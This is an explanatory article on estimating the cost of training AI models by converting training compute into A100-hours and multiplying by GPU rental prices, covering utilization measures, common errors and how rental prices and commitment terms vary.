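# Estimating AI training costs from A100-hours and GPU rental prices

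## What an A100-hour measures

Developers of large AI models seldom publish what they paid to train them. Outsiders who want a figure usually estimate how many hours of chip time the training took and multiply by the hourly price of renting the chip. For models of the early 2020s, that chip is most often NVIDIA's A100. An A100-hour is one A100 occupied for one hour, whether or not it is doing useful work. A hundred A100s running for a day use 2,400 A100-hours.

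The A100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs were first used to draw images on screens, which requires many small calculations at once, and AI models require the same kind of arithmetic. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. In training, the model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the parameters are then adjusted slightly to reduce the error in the prediction. The developer repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

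### The chip

NVIDIA announced in a press release on 14 May 2020 that the A100 was in full production and that the top cloud providers had adopted it. That version had 40 GB of memory. NVIDIA added an 80 GB version in November 2020.

Peak throughput, the highest rate of arithmetic the maker states for a given number format, matters more for cost estimates than any other specification. In the A100's data sheet, NVIDIA (2021) lists it as 312 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training large language models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 1 TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second.

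The 312 is easy to confuse with the 624 listed beside it, which applies only to "sparse" networks, where the developer has set some of the parameters to zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training runs don't work that way, so an estimator who uses 624 by mistake and keeps the same utilization halves the estimated cost. The A100 is also much slower in other formats, with peaks of 156 TFLOP/s in TF32, a format NVIDIA introduced for AI work, and 19.5 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Even for 16-bit numbers, the 312 applies only inside the Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Outside them, NVIDIA lists a 16-bit peak of 78.

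Every version of the A100 has the same peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, but some are cards that fit a standard server slot and others are modules that sit on a special board. Up to 16 modules can exchange data at 600 GB per second, while cards reach that speed only in pairs. Maximum power ranges from 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version. Rental prices differ too, so an A100-hour is a slightly imprecise unit.

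### Operations, speed and occupied time

People discussing training costs often confuse three quantities. Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, measured in FLOP, and depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Throughput is the speed of computation, in FLOP/s. GPU-hours measure how long the chips were reserved. The three are analogous to distance, speed and travel time, and GPU-hours include time spent idle, which renters still pay for.

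Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the total number of operations and the number per second. Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 article for the GPU rental company Lambda, gives the training compute of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of that year) as "3.14E23 FLOPS" and in the next sentence gives the speed of a chip as 28 TFLOPS. The size of the number usually shows which is meant, since a figure around 10^14 is the speed of one chip and a figure around 10^23 is the total for a training run.

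GPU-hours differ from hours on the clock because a large model doesn't fit on one GPU and has to be trained on several at once. Li calculated that GPT-3's parameters alone take up 700 GB at four bytes each, so a developer would need nine 80 GB A100s just to hold them.

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives all three quantities for the planned training of BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from the research collaboration BigScience. The project had 18 weeks on a French public supercomputer, with 52 servers of eight A100s each. The team set aside four servers as spares, which left 384 GPUs for 3,024 hours, or 1,161,216 A100-hours of occupied time. They assumed a speed of 100 TFLOP/s per GPU. Multiplying the A100-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by that speed gives about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the team rounded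 down by about 7 percent to allow for stoppages and a slow start.

Even in this simple case, what counts as "occupied" depends on who is counting and why, because the allocation included spare servers. A customer renting all 52 servers, including the spares, would have paid for 1,257,984 A100-hours, 8 percent more than the budget in the plan.

Le Scao and colleagues also warned that operation counts are "never directly measured, but always estimated", and that estimation practices vary widely between papers. GPU-hours come from a schedule or a log. When a developer has published them, they are therefore generally better evidence about cost than a FLOP figure, which can be converted to time only by assuming a speed.

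That assumption goes by the name of utilization: the fraction of peak throughput that a run achieves. BLOOM's planned 100 TFLOP/s against a peak of 312 is a utilization of 32 percent. (There are several ways to measure it, depending on which operations and which hours one includes, and they yield different percentages for the same run.)

### From operations to dollars

The whole method rests on one identity:

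> cost = training FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The useful work one GPU does in an hour is its peak throughput per second times its utilization times 3,600. Dividing the training compute by that figure gives the number of GPU-hours, and multiplying the GPU-hours by the hourly price per GPU gives the cost in dollars.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. If the A100s run at 40 percent utilization, each does about 125 trillion useful operations a second, or 4.5 × 10^17 an hour, so the run needs about 26,700 A100-hours. At an assumed $2 per A100-hour, the run costs about $53,000.

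The number of GPUs doesn't affect this estimate as long as utilization holds steady, and keeping it steady is a good part of the engineering on large clusters. One eight-GPU server would take 139 days and 256 GPUs a little over four, and either run would cost $53,000. The cost is proportional to the hourly price and inversely proportional to utilization. It would double if utilization were 20 percent instead of 40, and double again at $4 an hour.

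The rental price of a GPU depends on the terms. The on-demand price is the listed hourly rate for renting with no commitment. The reserved price is a lower rate for customers who commit to a fixed term, often one or three years. The spot price is for capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. Providers also tend to quote a price for a whole server, which the estimator has to divide by the number of GPUs. Li's price of $1.50 an hour for one V100, the A100's predecessor, was an eighth of Lambda's $12 an hour for a machine with eight.

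If the developer has published GPU-hours, only the last multiplication in the identity remains. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's family of language models of that name, reports 1,022,362 hours on 80 GB A100s for the largest model, which has 65 billion parameters. The paper uses this figure to calculate carbon emissions, first multiplying the hours by 400 watts per GPU and adding 10 percent for the data center's overhead to get 449 megawatt-hours. A cost estimate multiplies the hours by dollars per hour instead of watts.

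But some published A100-hour figures are calculated rather than measured. In the same table, Touvron and colleagues gave 809,472 A100-hours for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. That is exactly the total for 992 GPUs running for 34 days, a duration they assumed, citing the OPT team's public logs.

### Why outsiders count this way

An invoice would be better evidence than any of this, but outsiders almost never see one. Often they can't even tell which chips were used. According to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, at least 40 percent of top models have no discoverable sign of the hardware behind them. When a developer discloses the parameter and token counts but not the hours, the identity still gives an estimate of the hours, though a less certain one.

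Of the two inputs, price is easier to estimate than chip-hours because cloud companies publish their rates, though the terms on which large developers buy chips in bulk are usually private. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected 142 historical hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, including 90 cloud rental rates. They estimated the cost of each training run by multiplying the rental price per chip-hour by the number of chip-hours used. They made a second estimate from the purchase price of the hardware, adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity.

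The two approaches gave similar estimates of how fast costs were rising, 2.5 times a year from rental prices and 2.4 times from purchase prices, but the rental cost estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues concluded that cloud prices are a sound basis for estimating growth rates, but a weaker one for estimating the cost of an individual model whose developer owned its chips or had a special arrangement with a cloud company. Most of the leading developers fall into one of these two groups. For their models, a rental estimate is best read as what a customer would have paid to rent the same amount of chip time at the listed price.

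### From petaflop/s-days to A100-hours

Before the A100-hour came into use, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the growth of the largest training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a full day, or 86,400 seconds. This comes to 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which measures an amount of energy rather than a length of time. The petaflop/s-day similarly measures an amount of computation.

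OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, it counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs, the days of training and the chip's peak speed by an assumed utilization of 33 percent, a figure from its own experience. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s each, according to its paper. The second method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, and counting operations gave 0.0054.

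This second method estimates operations from GPU hours, which reverses the hours calculation in the cost identity. Someone pricing a model often knows the operations and needs to estimate the hours. Both calculations depend on utilization, so uncertainty about it affects both. The GPU-time method worked well for AlexNet, but OpenAI said it could easily be off by a factor of 2, occasionally more.

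Petaflop/s-days were still in use in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues reported their results in them that January, and the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave training compute in both petaflop/s-days and operations. Le Scao and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3,646 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 77 A100-hours at peak throughput and about 192 at 40 percent utilization.

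Providers rent out GPUs by time, not by the petaflop/s-day, so Li used GPU-years of 8,760 GPU-hours each to estimate the cost of GPT-3. He estimated that training would take 355 GPU-years on V100s and cost $4.6 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. In the same article, he gave 665 GPU-years for the same training on an RTX 8000, a different NVIDIA chip. A count of GPU-years or GPU-hours therefore means little unless one knows which GPU was used, which is why the unit includes the chip's name.

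By 2022, researchers were also using A100-hours to plan training runs. BigScience knew how many A100-hours it had before it chose BLOOM's size, and used that allowance to arrive at a range of 160 to 200 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues could later list the training hours for OPT, BLOOM and four sizes of LLaMA in one column, because all six models were trained on 80 GB A100s.

The A100 became the common unit because it was the chip people were using. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, found one model trained on A100s in the spring of 2021, 13 by the end of that year, 38 by the end of 2022 and 72 by the end of 2023. Over the same three years, the number trained on V100s grew by 37. The H100, the A100's successor, had only one model at the end of 2023. An estimate in A100-hours for a well-known model of this period therefore often describes the hardware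 the developer used, which avoids the error that converting between chips would add.

The A100 is still the most cited chip in academic work. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 15,327 citations in research papers for the year, against 9,823 for the H100 and its close relative the H200. The A100 is much less common in large installations. The clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain 41,208 A100s and 460,904 chips of the H100's generation. An estimate in A100-hours for a leading model of 2026 would have to be converted from hours on a newer chip, and A100s themselves are getting scarcer. The notes to State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), with data to 1 October, list them as a legacy generation with no new builds and several operators retiring their fleets.

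## Turning a training run into A100-hours

The method for calculating A100-hours depends on what the developer has disclosed. A published figure for the hours is the most reliable. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run in hours is usually almost as reliable. If the developer has disclosed neither, the estimator has to estimate the training compute and divide it by the speed each chip achieved, which requires more assumptions.

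EngGPT2, a recent Italian model with 16 billion parameters, makes it possible to compare all three methods. The technology company Engineering Group trained it on A100s. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the A100-hours, cluster size, run length, token count and utilization, which is more than most developers disclose.

### Hours the developer reports

EngGPT2's pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, took roughly 235,000 A100-hours, and later phases brought the total to about 250,000. Multiplying A100-hours by an hourly price gives a cost. That cost depends on which phases the developer counted, although for EngGPT2 the later ones add little.

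A whole project can take several times the A100-hours needed to train one set of models. *Pythia* (2023), a paper on a suite of research models in eight sizes, gives 136,070 A100-hours for training one model of each size. But the team trained two versions of each, on slightly different data, and then had to train both sets again, so the whole project took 544,280 A100-hours. The smaller figure is the right one for reproducing one set of models, but it would badly understate what the project used.

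Reported hours can also leave out time when the chips were reserved but not training. The *Pythia* figures come from multiplying the time per training step by the number of steps and the number of GPUs, so they exclude time lost to crashed servers and slow restarts. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version, on newer NVIDIA chips, and calls the figure an underestimate because it excludes failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. It estimates that a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs with overheads included. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 50% more, and a customer renting the cluster would pay for all of them.

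### Chips multiplied by days

If the developer gives the number of GPUs and the length of the run in days, the A100-hours are the number of GPUs times the number of days times 24. EngGPT2's pre-training ran for about 23 days on a maximum of 512 A100s, which gives 282,624 A100-hours. That is 20 percent more than the team reported, presumably because the run didn't use all 512 the whole time.

For a later phase, which taught the model to handle long documents, the same method gives about five times the reported figure. Ciarfaglia and colleagues gave "up to" 512 GPUs and about 20 hours, which multiply to 10,240 A100-hours, but reported only about 2,000. An estimator should treat the product as an upper limit when a paper uses phrases like "up to".

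The number of days can mislead too. A developer who says that training took two months may mean the time from the first step to the last, including weeks spent fixing problems or waiting for hardware. Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the 2023 announcement of an open model with 30 billion parameters, describes a two-month run that moved between several A100 clusters "as hardware availability changed" and finished on 256 H100s, so no single chip count applies to the whole run.

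Cottier and colleagues had this problem throughout their database. They could estimate chip-hours more often and more reliably than the number of chips or the training time, because they could calculate chip-hours from training compute and speed. They still judged these estimates accurate only to within a factor of three.

### Training compute divided by speed

A training run's A100-hours equal its training FLOP divided by the FLOP/s that each GPU achieved, then divided by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours. Multiplying the A100-hours by the hourly price of an A100 gives the cost.

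Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the parameters are the entries in the matrices. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes two operations per parameter for each token.

The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to find out how the parameters should change. In each layer, the chip computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters. It also computes how the error depends on the layer's input, which it needs before it can move on to the previous layer. Each of these costs about as much as the layer's forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Actually changing the parameters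 adds little, since developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens. Two and four make the six operations in Kaplan and colleagues' estimate:

> training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For MPT-30B, Databricks multiplied 6 by 30 billion parameters and 1.05 trillion tokens to get 1.89 × 10^23 FLOP. The first trillion tokens, run on A100s, account for 1.8 × 10^23 of that. Databricks reported that the A100s averaged just over 46 percent utilization, or about 144 TFLOP/s each, so this part of the run took about 350,000 A100-hours. The changes of cluster that made the chips-and-days method unusable don't affect this calculation.

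"Tokens" in this formula means tokens processed. The chat version of MPT-30B trained for six passes through a dataset of 1.54 billion tokens, so the number to use is 9.2 billion. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Chip makers count them as two when they state peak speeds, so an estimator has to double such a paper's total before dividing.

### Where the factor of six fails

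The rule assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token, so it doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. EngGPT2 has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so only about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active at a time. With 2.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP from the active parameters. Using all the parameters gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than five times too high.

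The error from counting all parameters instead of only the active ones grows as models get sparser. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives its training compute as 250 billion operations per token. Six times the active parameters is 222 billion, which is close, while six times all the parameters is about 4,000 billion. For a conventional model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, the same paper gives 2,448 billion operations per token, and the rule gives 2,430 billion.

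Long contexts cause a smaller error in the other direction. The context is the text that the model can take into account at once. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with others in the context, using operations that don't correspond to any parameter. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) calculates this effect for a standard design. Attention adds a fraction s/(6h) to the operations in each layer, where s is the context length in tokens and h is the width of the model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token).

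GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds less than 3 percent to the operation count, and most estimators ignore it. Attention adds a larger share in a narrower model with a longer context. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes the full count for an 8-billion-parameter model with a context of 8,192 tokens. Attention adds 12.9 billion operations per token to the 45 billion from the parameters, or 29 percent.

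Developers don't all count operations the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out attention, which made up only about 2 percent of operations in that training run because tokens couldn't attend to other documents in the same context.

### Recomputation and two kinds of utilization

Choosing the right speed to divide by is harder than counting the operations, mainly because developers measure speed in two ways. The two measures differ because of a technique for saving memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all can take more memory than the GPUs have, so many developers discard most of them and run the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them. This activation recomputation adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from six to about eight. The extra operations only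 reproduce the discarded activations, so they don't train the model any further.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) both divide operations per second by the chip's peak, which is 312 TFLOP/s for an A100. MFU counts only the six operations per parameter per token that the model needs. Chowdhery and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. HFU counts everything the chip does, including the repeated forward pass.

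Narayanan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3 shows how easily the two get mixed up. They worked on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models across many GPUs, and measured a speed of 140 TFLOP/s per GPU with 1,024 A100s. Their count of operations included recomputation, so their formula for training time uses eight:

> training time = 8 × tokens × parameters / (number of GPUs × FLOP/s per GPU)

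With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters, this gives 34 days, or about 835,000 A100-hours. This projection from the measured speed assumes that nothing goes wrong during the run.

The operation count and the speed must either both include recomputation or both exclude it. Using eight operations per parameter per token with 140 TFLOP/s, or six with 105 TFLOP/s, gives about 833,000 A100-hours (the small difference from 835,000 comes from rounding the number of days). Dividing the usual 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, by 140 TFLOP/s gives only 625,000 A100-hours, a quarter too few, because that speed includes recomputation and the operation count doesn't. The run's HFU, which counts recomputation, is 45 percent, and its MFU, which doesn't, is 34 percent.

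The gap between the two measures isn't always this large. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a way to recompute only the part of the attention step that takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For a model of GPT-3's size, this increases the number of operations by 2.7 percent instead of about a third. In tests on 64 A100s, it cut the time per training step from 18.13 seconds to 13.75, with an MFU of 51.4 percent and an HFU of 52.8 percent.

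The step times imply that the same model with full recomputation had an MFU of about 39 percent and an HFU of about 52 percent. The new method cut training time by almost a quarter but barely changed HFU, so MFU is more useful for estimating hours. If a source gives only a speed in TFLOP/s, the estimator needs to find out whether that figure counts recomputed operations.

The best way around the problem is to find how many tokens are processed per second, which doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives about 45,000 tokens per second for a 6-billion-parameter model on four H100s. At that rate, a billion tokens take about 25 H100-hours.

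The "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays is different from both MFU and HFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU falls because the chip is waiting for data from its memory. A developer who says that the GPUs were 95 percent utilized is probably quoting the figure from the monitoring software.

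### What to assume when the developer gives no speed

Epoch AI's older guide, cited above, suggests assuming 30 percent utilization for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. The current documentation for its database, *Estimation*, puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Both were written for people estimating training compute from hardware time, the reverse of the conversion here, and both recommend counting operations where possible because that avoids guessing the utilization. Converting compute to A100-hours requires that guess unless the developer has published the hours or the speed.

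The older guide also recommends calculating both ways when the information allows. For the models where Epoch AI could do so, the two estimates of training compute differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

Little data supports any default utilization rate. When Epoch AI studied what had driven the growth in training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models in its sample. Those estimates suggested a slight upward trend, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

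Even a perfectly organized run wouldn't reach 100 percent of peak speed. NVIDIA calculates its peak figures at the chip's boost clock, which the chip can't necessarily hold for weeks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a single A100 sustained at most 280 TFLOP/s, or 90 percent of peak, in a test that only multiplied large matrices. Real training also includes work that isn't matrix multiplication, and GPUs spend time exchanging data with one another.

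Software makes a large difference to how much time GPUs lose. Narayanan and colleagues compared their own system with ZeRO-3, another method of spreading a model over many GPUs, by running a GPT-3-sized model on 1,536 A100s. Their system reached 141 TFLOP/s per GPU, and ZeRO-3 reached 44. They projected that training would take 23 days with their system and 74 with ZeRO-3, or about 850,000 A100-hours against 2.7 million. On 384 GPUs the two systems performed nearly equally, so an estimate may need a different throughput assumption for the same software on a different cluster.

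MFU measured in A100 runs of conventional models is mostly between 32 and 50 percent. Narayanan and colleagues measured utilization of 43 to 52 percent for models from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters, but they counted recomputation, and the equivalent MFU is about 32 to 39 percent. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li reported regularly seeing an MFU above 40 percent in 2022, for example with a 13-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s.

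Papers from 2025 and 2026 show a wider range, partly because they cover more kinds of model and chip:

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives an average of 558 TFLOP/s on H100s, 56 percent of peak.
- *Neurograf v1* gives 48 to 52 percent for models of 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters on four H100s, and much less for the smallest and largest models in the family.
- *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses a range of 38 to 43 percent, which Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 on H100s.
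- EngGPT2's pre-training averaged 21 percent on A100s and peaked at 31. Later phases ran at 14 percent or less.
- The Beam model's pre-training reached 21 percent on NVIDIA's B300, a much newer chip.

Utilization percentages from newer chips don't carry over directly to the A100. MPT-30B's utilization fell from over 46 percent on A100s to over 35 percent on H100s. Each H100 processed 2.44 times as much text as an A100, but its peak speed was higher by a larger factor.

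For a conventional model trained by a competent team on A100s, 40 percent utilization seems a reasonable assumption, or closer to 35 percent if the team used full recomputation. Mixture-of-experts models probably need a lower figure, though the evidence is thin. Applying Epoch AI's 30 to 50 percent to EngGPT2's active parameters gives 80,000 to 134,000 A100-hours, but its team used 235,000.

Utilization assumptions at the top of the range need a good reason. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 55.2 percent for every A100 and H100 scenario in Brazil and Mexico, which is about as high as the best results above. At 40 percent utilization, each scenario would need 38 percent more GPUs.

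### Common mistakes and how to catch them

Whichever method produced the hours, the estimator can check them by calculating the effective utilization, which compares the operations the model needed with what the chips could have done at peak in all the hours counted. An A100 at peak does 1.12 × 10^18 operations an hour, so:

> effective utilization = 6 × active parameters × tokens / (A100-hours × 1.12 × 10^18)

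For a large pre-training run, a utilization figure far outside 20 to 55 percent is suspect. The table shows how some common mistakes change the calculated utilization of a run whose true utilization is 40 percent.

| Mistake | Estimated hours compared with true hours | Effective utilization that results |
|---|---|---|
| Using the sparse peak of 624 TFLOP/s | half | 80% |
| Using the TF32 peak of 156 TFLOP/s | 2 times | 20% |
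| Using the standard 32-bit peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Multiplying reported hours by utilization | 0.4 times | 100% |
| Dividing reported hours by utilization | 2.5 times | 16% |

People who get the peak wrong have usually read the wrong line of the data sheet. The mistake is easy to spot if the developer has published a speed. For example, Narayanan and colleagues' 140 TFLOP/s would be 718 percent of the 32-bit peak, so their model can't have trained in that format. When a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI's older guide suggests assuming 16-bit for large models from companies, which have the most to gain from it.

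The last two rows both count utilization twice. Reported hours already reflect it, since a less efficient run takes longer. Some people multiply the hours by 40 percent because they think only useful time should count, but the cloud company charges for every hour. Others divide by 40 percent because the cost identity has utilization in the denominator.

Some errors don't show up in this check. The mistaken 625,000 A100-hours for GPT-3 gives an effective utilization of 45 percent, which looks better than the correct 34 percent. Leaving out stoppages also gives a plausible result, because it makes the run look slightly more efficient than it was.

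An estimator can catch missing stoppages by comparing the hours with the dates of the run, or with the length of the reservation if the developer gives it. Venigalla and Li cite an incident from the OPT-175B logs in which 1,024 GPUs sat idle for about 30 minutes while the software returned to its place in the training data. That wasted about 500 GPU-hours, and large runs restart many times. Performance also takes time to recover after a restart. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this warm-up lowers the average MFU from 21 to 18 percent, which corresponds to about 17 percent more GPU-hours. The 18 percent average covers only executed steps, so it leaves out the time between a crash and the next step.

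EngGPT2 is a good test of the check because it falls just outside the range. Its 235,000 hours and 3 billion active parameters give an effective utilization of 17 percent, which is low enough to justify a second look. The reported hours are still plausible, because the team measured 21 percent and part of the difference comes from rounding the active parameters down to 3 billion. Using all 16 billion parameters would have given 91 percent, slightly above the utilization measured on an A100 that was only multiplying matrices.

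## Kinds of rental price and how to choose one

Once the number of GPU-hours is known, a cost estimate still needs a rental price, which can vary widely for the same chip on the same day. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists hourly prices for one H100 from $1.38 on small clouds and marketplaces to $12.29 from a hyperscaler (one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google). This range, about a factor of nine, can change an estimate more than utilization can, since moving utilization across its plausible range changes the estimate by less than a factor of three.

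Many of the examples below are for the H100 because most public data on how these prices behave is about that GPU. Providers sell A100 time on the same kinds of terms.

### What the hourly price pays for

The rental price covers more than the GPU. It also covers the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and fast links between the chips, as well as the network between servers, electricity and cooling. When Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of owning the equipment for large training runs, the AI chips made up 44 percent on average, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

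By one estimate, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU A100 server cost 1.66 times as much as eight A100s bought singly, and the network added another 23 percent of the server's cost. At those rates, a chip that sold for $15,000 in 2020 cost about $24,900 as part of a server and $30,600 as part of a cluster. A rental price also has to cover the building, staff, repairs and the provider's profit, which these figures leave out.

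Rental quotes differ in what they cover. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a Chinese index whose price covers a whole eight-GPU server, including value-added tax and the GPUs' electricity. A price without the tax would look lower for the same machine. Storage, monitoring and technical support also vary, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates GPU clouds on all three, as well as on their chips and network.

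Rental prices vary partly because hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds, which are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, attributes the difference to the hyperscalers' focus on large corporate customers.

### Commitment, interruption and bargaining

On-demand prices are the easiest to find, but they are usually high because the customer can leave at any time. A history of H100 prices by contract length appears alongside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In December 2025, the middle half of on-demand prices ran from $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, and the middle half of one-year contract prices ran from $1.45 to $2.00. The midpoint of the one-year range was about a third lower. The discount stayed between roughly 30 and 40 percent from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

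Then on-demand H100s sold out. SemiAnalysis recorded no on-demand price from February to April 2026, while one-year contracts rose to between $2.10 and $2.70. A provider's website can still list an hourly rate when no GPUs are available at that price.

A reserved price can understate the cost of a single run because the customer has to pay for the whole term. Suppose a company needs 128 H100s for 30 days, or 92,160 GPU-hours. At $2.40 an hour, the middle of the April range, the run costs about $221,000. But that price requires a one-year commitment, which costs $2.69 million for 128 GPUs, with about a quarter typically due in advance. The $221,000 figure is right only if the company has other work for the GPUs during the remaining eleven months or can rent them to someone else.

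AIMultiple, which tracks advertised GPU prices, warns that its low spot rates leave out the cost of restarting work after the provider takes the machines back. That cost may be trivial for a small job, but a large training run usually needs all its GPUs at once, so losing one server can stop the whole run and waste the work done since the last saved copy.

Marketplaces, where many owners list machines on one site, often individually, tend to have the lowest advertised prices. Large customers negotiate prices that are almost always private. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* values the work done on a university cluster at cloud list prices, but adds that anyone buying that much computing would negotiate a discount for commitment or use spot capacity. The same applies to nearly every training run large enough for outsiders to want to estimate its cost.

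### From a server to a GPU, and from a GPU to a cluster

In IntuitionLabs' survey, Google listed a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per GPU-hour. Mistaking the server price for the price of one GPU makes the estimate eight times too high. The earlier 10-billion-parameter example came to $53,000 at $2 per A100-hour, but multiplying the same hours by $16, the hourly price of a server with eight A100s, would give $427,000.

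One can't estimate the price of a cluster from the price of a single marketplace GPU. GPUs training a large model together constantly exchange results, and a cluster has a dedicated network for this. Five hundred GPUs from five hundred different owners would have to communicate over ordinary internet connections and would spend most of their time waiting. The network accounts for only part of the price difference, since it makes up less than a fifth of the equipment cost. The customer of a large cluster also pays for someone to keep thousands of chips working at once, which few companies can do. In an earlier edition of the ClusterMAX ratings, SemiAnalysis considered CoreWeave the only company besides the hyperscalers with experience reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

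For a small model that trains on one GPU, the marketplace price is fine. For LLaMA or GPT-3 it describes a different product.

### A rule for choosing the price

Cottier and colleagues had to choose prices for dozens of models, most of whose developers had disclosed nothing about their contracts, so they wrote down a rule:

1. Find prices for the chip that trained the model, from the cloud company its developer most likely used. For Google's laboratories that means Google Cloud, and for OpenAI, Microsoft Azure.
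2. Estimate when the developer obtained the hardware, by taking the publication date and subtracting the training time and two further months for preparation. If the training time is unknown, use 33 days, the approximate median in their data.
3. Take the price nearest to that date, and by default the price for a three-year commitment.

For a model published on 1 December 2022 with an unknown training time, the procurement date would be 29 August 2022. If no price exists for that chip and provider, the rule uses substitutes, such as prices for similar hardware.

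Cottier and colleagues use the three-year price by default, even though a training run lasts only weeks or months, because it approximates negotiated discounts that aren't public. They asked cloud providers for a few custom quotes, which turned out to be negotiable and could be "substantially lower than publicly listed prices". They concluded that the three-year price was the closest on average to what a developer would be quoted, even for a shorter commitment.

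This seems much better than using the on-demand price, which a developer renting a thousand GPUs has little reason to pay. It is also mechanical, so two people with the same price data should get the same answer, and nobody can choose a price to make a model look cheap or expensive.

The evidence for the default is thin. Cottier and colleagues mention only "a few" quotes, which came from one period of a market that has since changed a lot. When Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero", providers presumably had less reason to offer short-term customers a three-year price. The database is also sparse, since 90 rental prices spread over 24 kinds of chip would average fewer than four per chip.

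The date in the rule can also be far off. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI published it in March 2023. Someone who knew only the publication date would subtract 33 days and two months and get a procurement date around December 2022, at least three months after training had ended. Cottier and colleagues call the two months an educated guess and say it made little difference because their prices were sparse and stable over time. It could matter a lot when prices move by a fifth in a month, as H100 prices did in 2026.

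Comparing the rental estimates with two costs from developers showed errors in opposite directions. The estimate for OPT-175B was about 25 percent below the cost in Meta's training log. The estimate for BLOOM was about $2 million, while the cost calculated from the final run's share of the project's grant was roughly $1.2 million. The rule doesn't obviously overestimate or underestimate costs, though two models are too few to say much.

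### How the price indexes work

Since 2023, several companies have started publishing indexes that summarize GPU rental prices as a single number. Anyone who uses one still needs a rule for choosing an index, because each publisher decides differently which providers to count, which kinds of price to collect and how to average them.

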